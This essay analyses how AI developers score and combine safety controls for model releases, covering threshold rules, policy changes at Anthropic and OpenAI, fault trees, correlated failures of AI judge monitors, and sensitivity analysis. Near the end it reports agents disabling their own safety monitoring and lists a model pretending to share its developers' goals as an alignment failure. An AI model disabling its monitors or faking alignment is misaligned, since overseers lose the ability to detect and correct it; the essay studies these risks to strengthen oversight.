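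The policy still requires a delay in two situations, both limited to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Both will probably be rare, since rivals are seldom far behind and seldom disclose their security.

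### When sound controls fail a strict checklist

A rule that requires every control to pass becomes more likely to reject a sound release as the list of controls grows. Suppose a release has 20 sound controls, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly failing its assessment, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 pass is 0.95^20, or 36%. For the release to have a 95% chance of passing, each control's error rate would have to fall to about 0.26%.

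The table compares two ways of relaxing the rule.

| Rule | Chance that 20 sound controls pass |
|---|---|
| All 20 must pass | 36% |
| One may fail | 74% |
| All must pass, but each failed control gets one new test | 95% |

Allowing one failure is dangerous if the failed control could be the only protection against theft. CMMC's approach is better because it lets only items with small consequences stay open. CMMC also needs such an allowance more than most systems do, because it has 110 requirements. If each had a 1% chance of being wrongly marked as failed, a contractor that met them all would get a perfect result only 33% of the time.

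Retesting keeps every requirement in place, but it also gives bad controls a second chance to pass. A broken control with a 20% chance of passing one test has a 36% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests. Retesting also helps less when the errors have a common source, because an assessor who misreads a requirement will probably misread it again.

A company that sees many false failures may start to ignore the checklist, which would be worse than a shorter checklist. It therefore makes sense to reserve hard requirements for controls whose failure would by itself push a risk past the tolerance, and to score the rest.

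### Cliff edges

A threshold turns a tiny difference in a measurement into a large difference in what a company has to do. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI capabilities are improving at double the earlier rate, or the company expects them to, and if automation plausibly explains much of the increase. This leaves aside the separate case of a model that could replace all of the company's researchers.

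In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Nobody could measure the acceleration to within 0.03, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning.

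On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, had stated that this model did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns the company's overall rate of progress. But when a threshold can refer to either, it is hard for outsiders to tell which requirements now apply, and Anthropic was still working out the implications.

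One remedy is to act before a model reaches the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but it admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It wrote a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for all clearly more capable models, so much less depended on the uncertain measurement. In its current policy, Anthropic also suggests adding earlier thresholds with milder requirements, which would replace one large step with several small ones.

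Another remedy is to state how certain the result must be. For the invented release, a test with 59 independent, realistic theft attempts and no successes would give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, since 0.95^59 is slightly less than 0.05. But a control with a true miss rate of 2%, well within the tolerance, would catch all 59 attempts only about 30% of the time. The company would have to pay for more attempts and allow a few successes, or accept that it will sometimes delay a release unnecessarily.

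### Effort aimed at the threshold, and exemptions

Thresholds also affect where teams put their effort. A floor of 50 gives a team whose control scores 49 a strong incentive to gain one more point, but no incentive to improve further. Under CMMC, a contractor with 26 one-point gaps scores 84 and needs to close four of them to reach 88. It will naturally choose the cheapest four that the rules allow, which may not be the ones that matter most. The 180-day deadline limits the damage because the contractor must close the remaining gaps by then.

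The easiest way to get an AI control over a threshold may be to tailor it to the test. For example, a team can raise a classifier's score by training it on the known test attacks without improving it against new ones. Assessors should keep some of the attacks secret, and should let improvements above the threshold keep raising the total score.

Exemptions weaken a requirement less visibly. CMMC lets a contractor count a requirement as met for equipment that cannot comply, such as some medical devices, if the contractor documents the exception and any measures that make up for it. Anthropic lets some trusted users bypass its classifiers, which is reasonable for people who study dangerous biology for legitimate purposes. But the classifier's score covers only the other users. If 5% of misuse attempts on the invented release came from exempt accounts, the classifier's overall miss rate would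 be 14.5% instead of 10%, and its score would fall from 90 to 85.5. The assessors should count exempt accounts in the score or assess them as a separate deployment.

An exemption can also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a clause that Fortune (2025) reported had drawn criticism. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met.

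### Requirements that weaken as they come due

A company that sets its own hard requirements can also change them, and it has the strongest reason to do so when a requirement is about to harm its interests. This pattern is easier to see at Anthropic than at other companies because Anthropic has kept an unusually detailed public record of its changes.

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter one had led to rushed tests. Some evaluations had also not been designed to show the required safety margin, a sixfold buffer in scale before a model became dangerous. The new policy dropped the sixfold requirement because, Anthropic said, the science could not support a precise buffer. Both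 explanations are plausible, and the company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for the third level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied that level to a model for the first time. Anthropic justified the narrower standard by arguing that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument may be right, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

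The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards. It described a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, those others set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

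This is a serious argument about whether a company should release a model, but it has no bearing on whether the model is safe. A release can fail its requirements and still be less harmful than the alternative. The company should then record both findings instead of lowering the requirements until the release passes. Anthropic partly does this by promising to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

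OpenAI drew a different conclusion from the same competitive pressure. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted it as saying that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation, and that democratic governments must set the rules. Anthropic said the same week that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause development.

Both companies have paused some work despite giving up a commitment to pause. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold on 18 August. In November, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced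 AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused general releases. However, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI development rather than halting it, which it calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

Some targets slip, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months early. Such goals and delays are voluntary, so outsiders cannot count on the next one. A hard requirement is more dependable if someone outside the release team must approve any change to it, and if changes apply only to releases after the one under assessment.

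## Combining controls that depend on one another

The assessors need the joint miss rate to check a limit that covers several controls together, such as the 0.5% limit on misuse. That rate depends on how the controls connect and how often they miss the same cases.

### Controls in series and in parallel

Controls are in series when all of them must work. Detection and response are the usual example, since an alert stops nothing until somebody acts on it. The share of harmful cases stopped is the share detected multiplied by the share of detected cases that get a response in time. If account monitoring flagged 80% of misuse attempts but staff acted in time on only half of the alerts, the two controls together would stop 40% of attempts. The other 60% would get through, even though monitoring failed to flag only 20%.

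Responses are often late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and stopping the agent does not undo it. A response may also never come. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026, but the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Assessors should count a case as caught only if the response came early enough to prevent the harm.

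Controls are in parallel when any one of them is enough. A harmful attempt then succeeds only if every control misses it. If the misses are independent, the joint miss rate is the product of the separate miss rates:

q = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

For the invented release, this gives:

| Pathway | Miss rates | Attempts that succeed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10% × 10% × 20% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Damaging actions | 20% × 10% × 20% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
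| Theft | 80% | 80% | 5% |

If the company switched off account monitoring, misuse would succeed in 1% of attempts. That is above the limit, but the other two controls would still stop 99%. The minimum would be zero, as if the release had no protection against misuse. If monitoring stayed on but alerts were answered late, as in the example above, the rate would be 0.6%, which is also above the limit.

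Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes rules for combining safety evidence automatically while a company assembles a system. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, the suggested cautious rule gives the pair 0.6. This would be too pessimistic for two controls that can each stop an attack alone. If one stops 80% of attacks and the other stops 60%, the pair stops at least 80%, and 92% if their misses are independent. Zhao's rule for dependencies, under which a broad claim about a system holds only if every claim supporting it holds, suits controls in series better.

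Adding parallel controls can increase false alarms, because any one of them can block a request. Three controls that each wrongly block 2% of legitimate requests would together block 5.9% if their errors were independent. A company that adds controls to reduce the joint miss rate should also report the joint false alarm rate.

### Several pathways

To get from the pathways to a total, the assessors can add up the expected losses:

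L = a_1 q_1 h_1 + a_2 q_2 h_2 + … + a_m q_m h_m

Here q is a pathway's joint miss rate. As before, a is the number of attempts and h is the harm from each success, which now counts only the harm that remains after incident response. If, as assumed earlier, there are 1,000 misuse attempts for every attempted theft and a theft does 100 times as much harm, and if damaging actions are as common and as harmful as misuse, the expected losses are 2 from misuse, 4 from damaging actions and 80 from theft. These expected losses can be added together even if the pathways depend on one another. However, dependence makes it more likely that several losses happen at once, which could overwhelm the incident response team.

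The sum works best for accidents and for attackers who stay on one pathway. An adversary who is free to choose will take the easiest pathway. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime could try to get it through the company's service, or steal the weights and run the model without the company's filters. A single attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time on the first pathway and 80% on the second. Better refusals would not stop this person from choosing theft.

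Which pathway is easiest depends on how many attempts the adversary can make. Misuse attempts take few resources, and somebody who could make 1,000 independent ones would have an 86% chance of at least one success, which is higher than the chance of a single theft succeeding. Account monitoring is valuable partly because it can stop such a series early. For pathways with determined attackers, the assessors should therefore compare the chance of success over a whole campaign, using the same budget for each pathway.

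### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to record how failures combine. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works down to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. In the invented release, the top event is that a harmful attempt succeeds on at least one pathway, so an OR gate connects it to misuse, damaging actions and theft. Misuse has an AND gate below it because it succeeds only if controls 1, 2 and 3 all fail. Damaging actions also have an AND gate, for controls 4, 5 and 6. Theft needs only the failure of control 7.

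A cut set is a set of failures that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one failure from the set would prevent the top event. The invented release has three minimal cut sets: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7}. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} also causes the top event, but it isn't minimal because the top event would still occur without failure 4. Assessors can list the minimal cut sets before they have any numbers. Those with a single member deserve attention first, which here means {7}, the failure of model-weight security.

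The structure function states the same information as a formula. Let x_i be 1 if control i works and 0 if it fails. The function s is 1 if no harm gets through and 0 otherwise:

s = [1 − (1 − x_1)(1 − x_2)(1 − x_3)] × [1 − (1 − x_4)(1 − x_5)(1 − x_6)] × x_7

Each bracket describes a parallel group and equals 1 if at least one of its controls works. The three brackets are multiplied because the pathways are in series, meaning the system is safe only if every pathway is blocked. If the failures are independent and each control appears only once in the formula, the assessors can replace each x_i with the probability that control i works. This gives 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.2, or about 0.199. If each pathway faced one attempt, there would be about a 20% chance that all three attempts failed.

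Fault trees are especially useful for finding weaknesses that several controls share. Suppose the company exempts some trusted accounts from refusals, the classifier and monitoring, and 1% of misuse attempts come from those accounts. The exemption is then a minimal cut set with one member. Misuse would succeed in 1.2% of attempts (1% from exempt accounts and just under 0.2% from the rest), and most of the successes would come from the exemption, which none of the three control scores reflects.

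A tree covers only the failures that somebody thought of, and it can easily miss harm that components cause together without any of them failing. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical mental-health chatbot at a company. An employee tells the chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another service classifies the case as a crisis, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file.

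Controls can also change each other's miss rates. For instance, if the misuse classifier blocks requests before account monitoring records them, monitoring has less evidence of each attacker's behaviour and will probably miss more attackers. Neumann and Singh recommend auditing components separately and in combination. For a release, assessors should therefore test the controls in the order and configuration in which they will run.

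### Why controls fail together

The products above are correct only if the controls miss cases independently. A common-cause failure, such as a faulty update that disables all of them, breaks this assumption.

The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for this. It assumes that a fraction β of each control's misses comes from a shared cause that makes every control miss, while the rest are independent. For n controls that each have a miss rate of q, the joint miss rate is approximately:

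βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

The table uses a miss rate of 10% for each control.

| Number of controls | Joint miss rate if β = 0 | Joint miss rate if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

With β at 0.1, the third control helps a little and the fourth hardly at all, because neither affects the 1% of cases that come from the shared cause. However many such controls the company added, it could not meet a limit of 0.5% unless β were below 0.05. Once another control would help this little, the company would do better to remove the shared cause.

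The model is crude, since a real cause may disable two controls out of three. It also suggests that there must be some identifiable event behind every joint failure, when it may simply be that some cases are hard for everything. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains this with a model that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985. Let m_1 and m_2 be the chances that two controls miss a particular case. If the controls are independent on any given case, the joint miss rate over all cases is:

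average of m_1 × average of m_2 + covariance of m_1 and m_2

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one control tend to be hard for the other. Suppose that one case in ten is hard, and that two controls each miss 55% of hard cases and 5% of the others. Each misses 10% of cases overall, so multiplying their miss rates gives 1%. But both would miss 3.25% of cases, even though they share no component and no single event disables both.

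The covariance can also be negative. If a different tenth of cases were hard for each control, with no overlap, the same two controls would jointly miss only 0.75% of cases. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller made this point in 1989, and it is the best argument for choosing controls that work in very different ways.

The classic test of independence comes from software engineering. Some engineers proposed running several separately written versions of a program and taking a majority vote, on the assumption that different programmers would make different mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 random tests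 to be accepted.

Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million test cases and compared its answers with those of a trusted reference program. Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But versions failed together substantially more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

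Some supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it. The programmers were students working on one small problem, so the effect may differ in size on other projects, though it probably runs in the same direction. Ghanem reports that two research groups repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents and again found many shared failures.

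Testing can show that a pathway's joint miss rate is below a limit only if the limit is fairly high. About 600 independent attempts on a pathway without a success would give 95% confidence that its joint miss rate is below 0.5%. A limit of one in a million would take about three million such attempts. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They also consider the other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

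### A test of stacked AI controls

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often five controls on AI agents miss the same cases. Each control checks an agent's proposed action before it runs, as the action filter and the AI action reviewer do in the invented release. One control was a layer of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The other four were AI judges, language models that read the action and decide what to do with it. One judge came from OpenAI and three came from Anthropic.

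Yang tested all five controls on the same 1,119 actions from three collections, each labeled with the correct decision. The correct decision was to block 560 of the actions, allow 379, and only warn about the other 180, which Yang left out of the error rates. The table shows the results for two pairs of controls on the 560 actions that should be blocked.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Predicted joint miss rate | Observed joint miss rate | Effective layers |
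|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 cases) | 2.06 |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 cases) | 1.32 |

The rule layer and the judge did about as well together as independent controls would. The two judges both missed the same case nearly five times as often as the product of their miss rates predicts. In the beta-factor model, a β of about 0.46 would produce that many joint misses. Adding Anthropic's third judge to the pair reduced the joint misses only from 29 to 26.

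The last column is Yang's measure of how many independent layers a stack is worth:

effective layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the controls' separate miss rates. Two independent controls score 2. The score falls to 1 if both controls miss exactly the same cases. If their miss rates differ, the lowest possible score is above 1. For example, controls that miss 10% and 50% of cases would score 1.54 even if the second missed every case the first missed. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score next to each result.

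The results also depend on how one counts escalation, in which a control passes an action to a human instead of blocking or allowing it. Yang did the analysis both ways.

| Effective layers | Escalation counts as caught | Escalation counts as not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the four judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Rule layer and any one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

The gap between the two kinds of pair holds under both counting methods, but five other conclusions changed with the method. OpenAI's judge escalated 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't, so it went from the best judge to an ordinary one. Counting escalated actions as caught is right only if somebody reviews them, and Yang had no data on human reviewers. Assessors should measure the reviewers too, since escalation and review are in series.

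Yang also found that a control's own miss rate is a poor measure of what it adds to the other controls. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations as misses, but they caught nothing that had got past any combination of three judges. A company that rewarded the team for the lower miss rate would have rewarded a change that did not improve the combined controls.

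Using judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Yang later tested a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on two of the three collections. That judge and OpenAI's were together worth only 1.26 layers when escalations were counted as not stopped.

No adversary adapted to the controls during the test, so the near-perfect score of the rule layer and judge gives no assurance against someone deliberately looking for cases that both miss. Yang found no detectable correlation between the rule layer and the judges, but did not establish that they were independent, because a formal test for near-independence failed. The first pair had only seven joint misses, so its true joint-miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%.

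Controls that fail independently can still miss many cases. In one of the three collections, the rule layer missed 52.9% of the actions it should have blocked, so it let through about half of what its partner missed. All three collections came from the project that built the rule layer. On another team's test set, where every control missed most cases, the misses in pairs of a rule layer and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

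In 50 of 112 batches, the service answered with a different version of one judge than Yang had requested. In 36 of these, the only sign was the model name in the log. Assessors who repeat the test without recording the version for every case may unknowingly combine results from two different controls.

### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Yang's judges overlapped even though different companies had trained them. Ghanem plausibly suggests that models from different suppliers often learn from much of the same public data, so they may classify the same mistakes as normal. Standards for checking software rely on organisational independence, meaning separate teams, managers and budgets, but two organisations could fully meet that requirement while licensing the same model. Ghanem presents no new experiment, but the argument is a reason for assessors to check what two controls have in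 common before multiplying their failure rates.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about alignment techniques, methods of making a model behave as its developers intend. They consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, using all ten is no safer than using one, and a single technique that failed 1% of the time would be safer.

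Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are relatively cheap and fit easily into current training:

- training on human ratings of a model's answers
- training on ratings by another AI model
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model

By their analysis, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

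- AI capabilities grow very far or very suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- The model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way.

Other techniques, such as debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal signals for concepts such as honesty. Only the last of the five conditions clearly threatens both techniques. It also threatens every other technique in the comparison except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

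Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on judgment rather than measured failures. Two techniques that share a vulnerability may still fail on different occasions, so an assessor can't put these results into a formula but can use them to look for possible common causes of failure. In the invented release, trained refusals count as one control, however many training methods produced them. Scoring each method as a separate layer would probably overstate the protection.

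Human reviewers can also lose their independence. Ghanem suggests that a reviewer who reads the AI's verdict first is more likely to repeat its mistakes, and recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. The evidence for this is only indirect so far, but the precaution takes little effort.

The system that the controls watch can itself be a common cause of their failure. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported two incidents in which OpenAI's agents had weakened the safety monitoring around them. If the agent in the invented release switched off all three of its controls in 1% of its attempts at damaging actions, the success rate on that pathway would rise from 0.4% to 1.4%. The company should keep at least one control that the agent has no permission to change.

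### The invented release without independence

Trained refusals and the misuse classifier both rely on language models that read the same request, so they resemble Yang's pairs of judges. The action filter and the AI action reviewer are more like the rule layer and a judge. This is only an analogy, but it gives the assessors a reason to test the first pair before they trust the product of the two controls' miss rates.

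Suppose the test shows that refusals and the classifier both miss 5% of misuse attempts, not the 1% expected if they were independent. If account monitoring is independent of both, 5% × 20% = 1% of misuse attempts succeed. That is twice the limit, although no control's individual score has changed.

| Assumption | Misuse | Damaging actions | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses are independent | 0.2% | 0.4% | 80% |
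| Refusals and classifier jointly miss 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 80% |
| The controls on each pathway overlap as much as possible | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Limit | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% |

The third row follows because the joint miss rate can never be higher than that of the best single control. Without evidence about overlap, the assessors know only that misuse succeeds in between 0% and 10% of attempts. The damaging-actions pathway has very little room for error. A shared cause that disabled all three of its controls in one attempt out of 500 would bring its joint miss rate to 0.6%. Theft exceeds its limit under every assumption.

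To measure the overlap, the assessors should run every harmful test case through every control on a pathway, even after one control has caught it, and record each result separately. In normal operation, the first control to catch a case usually ends the process, so the logs don't show whether the others would have caught it. The assessors can then compare the rate of joint misses with the product of the separate miss rates. On the misuse pathway, refusals and the classifier can jointly miss up to 2.5% of cases without breaking the limit, provided that monitoring is independent of them.

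### When there are no probabilities

Some controls have scores but no miss rates. The Choquet integral is a way to combine such scores while allowing for interactions. Instead of a weight for each control, the assessors choose a value v between 0 and 1 for every possible group of controls. The full set has a value of 1, the empty set has a value of 0, and adding a control to a group can never lower its value. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, and x_(0) set to 0, the combined score is:

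C = Σ (x_(i) − x_(i−1)) × v(A_i)

A_i is the group of controls that score at least x_(i). For two controls, the result is the lower score plus a share of the gap between the two scores. That share is the value assigned to the higher-scoring control on its own.

Suppose detection scores 90 and response scores 20. Detection is of very little use without a response, so the assessors might give it a value of 0.1 on its own. The combined score is then 20 + 70 × 0.1, or 27, compared with a plain average of 55. If the same scores belonged to two filters that could each do most of the job alone, the assessors might give the better filter a value of 0.8, and the combined score would be 76. The weighted average, the minimum and the maximum are all special cases of the formula.

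The drawback is that the assessors must choose a value for each group of controls, and eight controls form 254 groups besides the empty set and the full set. Allowing interactions only between pairs reduces this to 35 free values, which is still a lot to justify from opinion alone. The result is also still a score, so the assessors can't compare it with a risk tolerance stated as the share of attempts that succeed. The method is best suited to groups of two or three controls, such as the parts of an incident response plan, where the assessors know which ones depend on each other but can't measure how often they fail.

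## Testing whether the verdict survives other reasonable choices

An assessment usually involves several uncertain choices. Varying them together shows how often the verdict changes, which can differ a lot from what varying them one at a time suggests. Statisticians use uncertainty analysis to measure how much the result varies, and sensitivity analysis, in its narrow sense, to find which choices cause the variation.

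The procedure below follows the OECD handbook, with the verdict added:

1. List the uncertain choices: the scores, their scaling, the weights, the combination rule and the treatment of missing data.
2. Set a defensible range for each. The range for a score can come from repeated tests or from the gap between two scorers, and the range for a weight from the experts' disagreement.
3. Draw a value for every choice at random, calculate the total and record whether the release passes.
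4. Repeat this thousands of times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation.
5. Report how often the verdict changes and which choices change it.

The random draw can select a method as well as a number. When the OECD tested the United Nations technology index, it randomly selected the normalisation, the combination rule, the weighting method, one of 20 experts to supply the weights, and an indicator to leave out. On average, the 23 countries moved almost three places from their original ranks.

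The assessors should set the ranges before they see the results. The share of runs that pass is not the probability that the release is safe, because it depends on which ranges and methods the assessors include. For example, including ten minor variants of the arithmetic mean would add ten passes without making the release any safer.

### Flip points in the invented release

A simple first step is to find each flip point, the value at which the verdict changes if everything else stays the same. The table lists these points for the two rules under which the invented release passes.

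| Choice | Value used | Arithmetic mean fails if it is | Geometric mean fails if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on model-weight security | 20 | Never, even at 0 | Below 19.3 |
| Score on the stop-and-rollback procedure | 80 | Below 30 | Below 77.2 |
| Weight of model-weight security, with the other controls sharing the rest equally | 12.5% | Above 22.2% | Above 12.8% |
| Old score that becomes the new zero | 0 | Never, if the pass mark is rescaled too | Above about 1.7 |

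The third row is easy to check for the arithmetic mean. The other seven controls average 84.3, so with a weight of w on model-weight security, the total is 84.3 − 64.3w. The total falls to 70 when w is 2/9.

The geometric pass is too fragile to rely on. It becomes a fail if model-weight security scores 19 instead of 20, and no realistic test of defences against theft could distinguish those two scores. The arithmetic pass is sturdier, but it becomes a fail if the only control against theft gets a weight of more than 2/9, which would be easy to defend.

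Errors in the scores make little difference to the arithmetic verdict. Suppose the score on model-weight security has a standard deviation of 20, because theft is hard to test, and the other seven scores have a standard deviation of 5. If all the errors are independent, the variance of the equal-weight mean is:

(20² + 7 × 5²) / 8² = 575 / 64 = 8.98

The standard deviation is therefore 3.0, and model-weight security accounts for 400/575, or 70%, of the variance. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, the release fails in only about 2% of runs.

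A verdict can be this stable and still be wrong. The weakest control barely changes the arithmetic mean, so the pass is robust but hides the problem. Comparing the theft pathway with the risk tolerance gives a verdict that is stable for a better reason, because the control's score falls 75 points short of the limit and that comparison does not depend on the weights or the combination rule.

### Which choice causes the variation

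Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of a result among the choices that cause it. Let Y be the result and X_i one uncertain choice. The first-order index is:

S_i = V(E(Y | X_i)) / V(Y)

To calculate the share of the variance in Y that X_i causes on its own, one fixes X_i at a value, averages Y over all the other choices, and repeats this for each value of X_i. The share is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of Y.

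The total index also counts interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. With X_~i standing for every choice except X_i, it is:

S_Ti = E(V(Y | X_~i)) / V(Y)

Here one fixes all the other choices, measures how much Y still varies as X_i changes, and averages that variation over the settings of the other choices. If the choices don't interact, the two indices are equal and the first-order indices add up to 1. In the example above, both indices are 0.70 for model-weight security and 0.04 for each of the other seven scores.

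When the rule and the weights vary too, the effects of the different choices interact. The next table shows the invented release's total under two rules, two sets of weights and two scores on model-weight security, all treated as equally likely. The pathway weights are a quarter each for misuse, damaging actions, theft and incident response.

| Rule | Weights | Model-weight security scores 15 | Model-weight security scores 25 |
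|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Equal for each control | 75.6 (passes) | 76.9 (passes) |
| Geometric mean | Equal for each control | 67.8 (fails) | 72.3 (passes) |
| Arithmetic mean | Equal for each pathway | 66.3 (fails) | 68.8 (fails) |
| Geometric mean | Equal for each pathway | 54.2 (fails) | 61.6 (fails) |

Three of the eight versions pass. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the variance of the verdict is 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/64. When controls are weighted equally, 3/4 of the versions pass, and when pathways are weighted equally, none do. The variance of those two averages is 9/64, so the first-order index for the weights is 9/64 ÷ 15/64 = 0.60.

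| Choice | First-order index for the score | First-order index for the verdict | Total index for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Combination rule | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Score on model-weight security | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The combination rule causes about a third of the variance in the score but, on its own, very little of the variance in the verdict, because every version with pathway weights fails whichever rule is used. Assessors who need a verdict should therefore calculate the indices for both the score and the verdict.

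The OECD recommends first settling the choice with the highest first-order index, because knowing its true value would reduce the variance most. It says a choice with a total index of zero can stay at any value in its range. In this example, the company should settle the weights before it pays for a better theft test.

In the OECD's analysis, the first-order indices added up to 0.50, so interactions caused half of the variation in how far countries moved. The choice of weighting method had a first-order index of 0.04 but a total index of 0.33. Someone who changed only the weighting method could easily have concluded that it hardly mattered.

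The OECD then repeated the analysis using only the arithmetic mean as the combination rule. The rankings became much more stable, and most of the remaining variation came from the weighting method and the choice of expert. Normalisation hardly mattered in either analysis. The treatment of missing data, which the OECD varied only in the second analysis, hardly mattered either. The OECD recommends that the makers of an index agree on the combination rule first, because otherwise the index is very unlikely to be robust.

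The calculation takes little computing time. The method the OECD uses needs n(k + 2) recalculations for k uncertain choices, where n is usually in the hundreds or thousands. Six choices and an n of 1,000 would take 8,000 recalculations of a simple formula, and nobody has to test the model again.

### Anthropic's lead in SaferAI's ratings

The same approach works on published scores. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point in the equal-weight average of the four dimensions that Stelling and colleagues scored for SaferAI. Anthropic is 14 points ahead on governance and 3 ahead on risk treatment, but 6 behind on risk identification and 7 behind on risk analysis and evaluation. If governance has a weight of g and the other three share the rest equally, Anthropic's lead is:

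14g − (10/3)(1 − g)

This reaches zero when g is 19.2%, so Anthropic loses first place if the weight on governance falls from 25% to below 19.2%. It also loses first place if the weight on risk identification rises above 36%, or the weight on risk analysis and evaluation rises above 34%, with the others again sharing the rest equally. If every possible set of weights were equally likely, Anthropic would have a 57% chance of leading.

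Other parts of the ranking don't depend on the weights. Anthropic scores higher than third-placed G42 on every dimension, so no set of weights can put G42 ahead.

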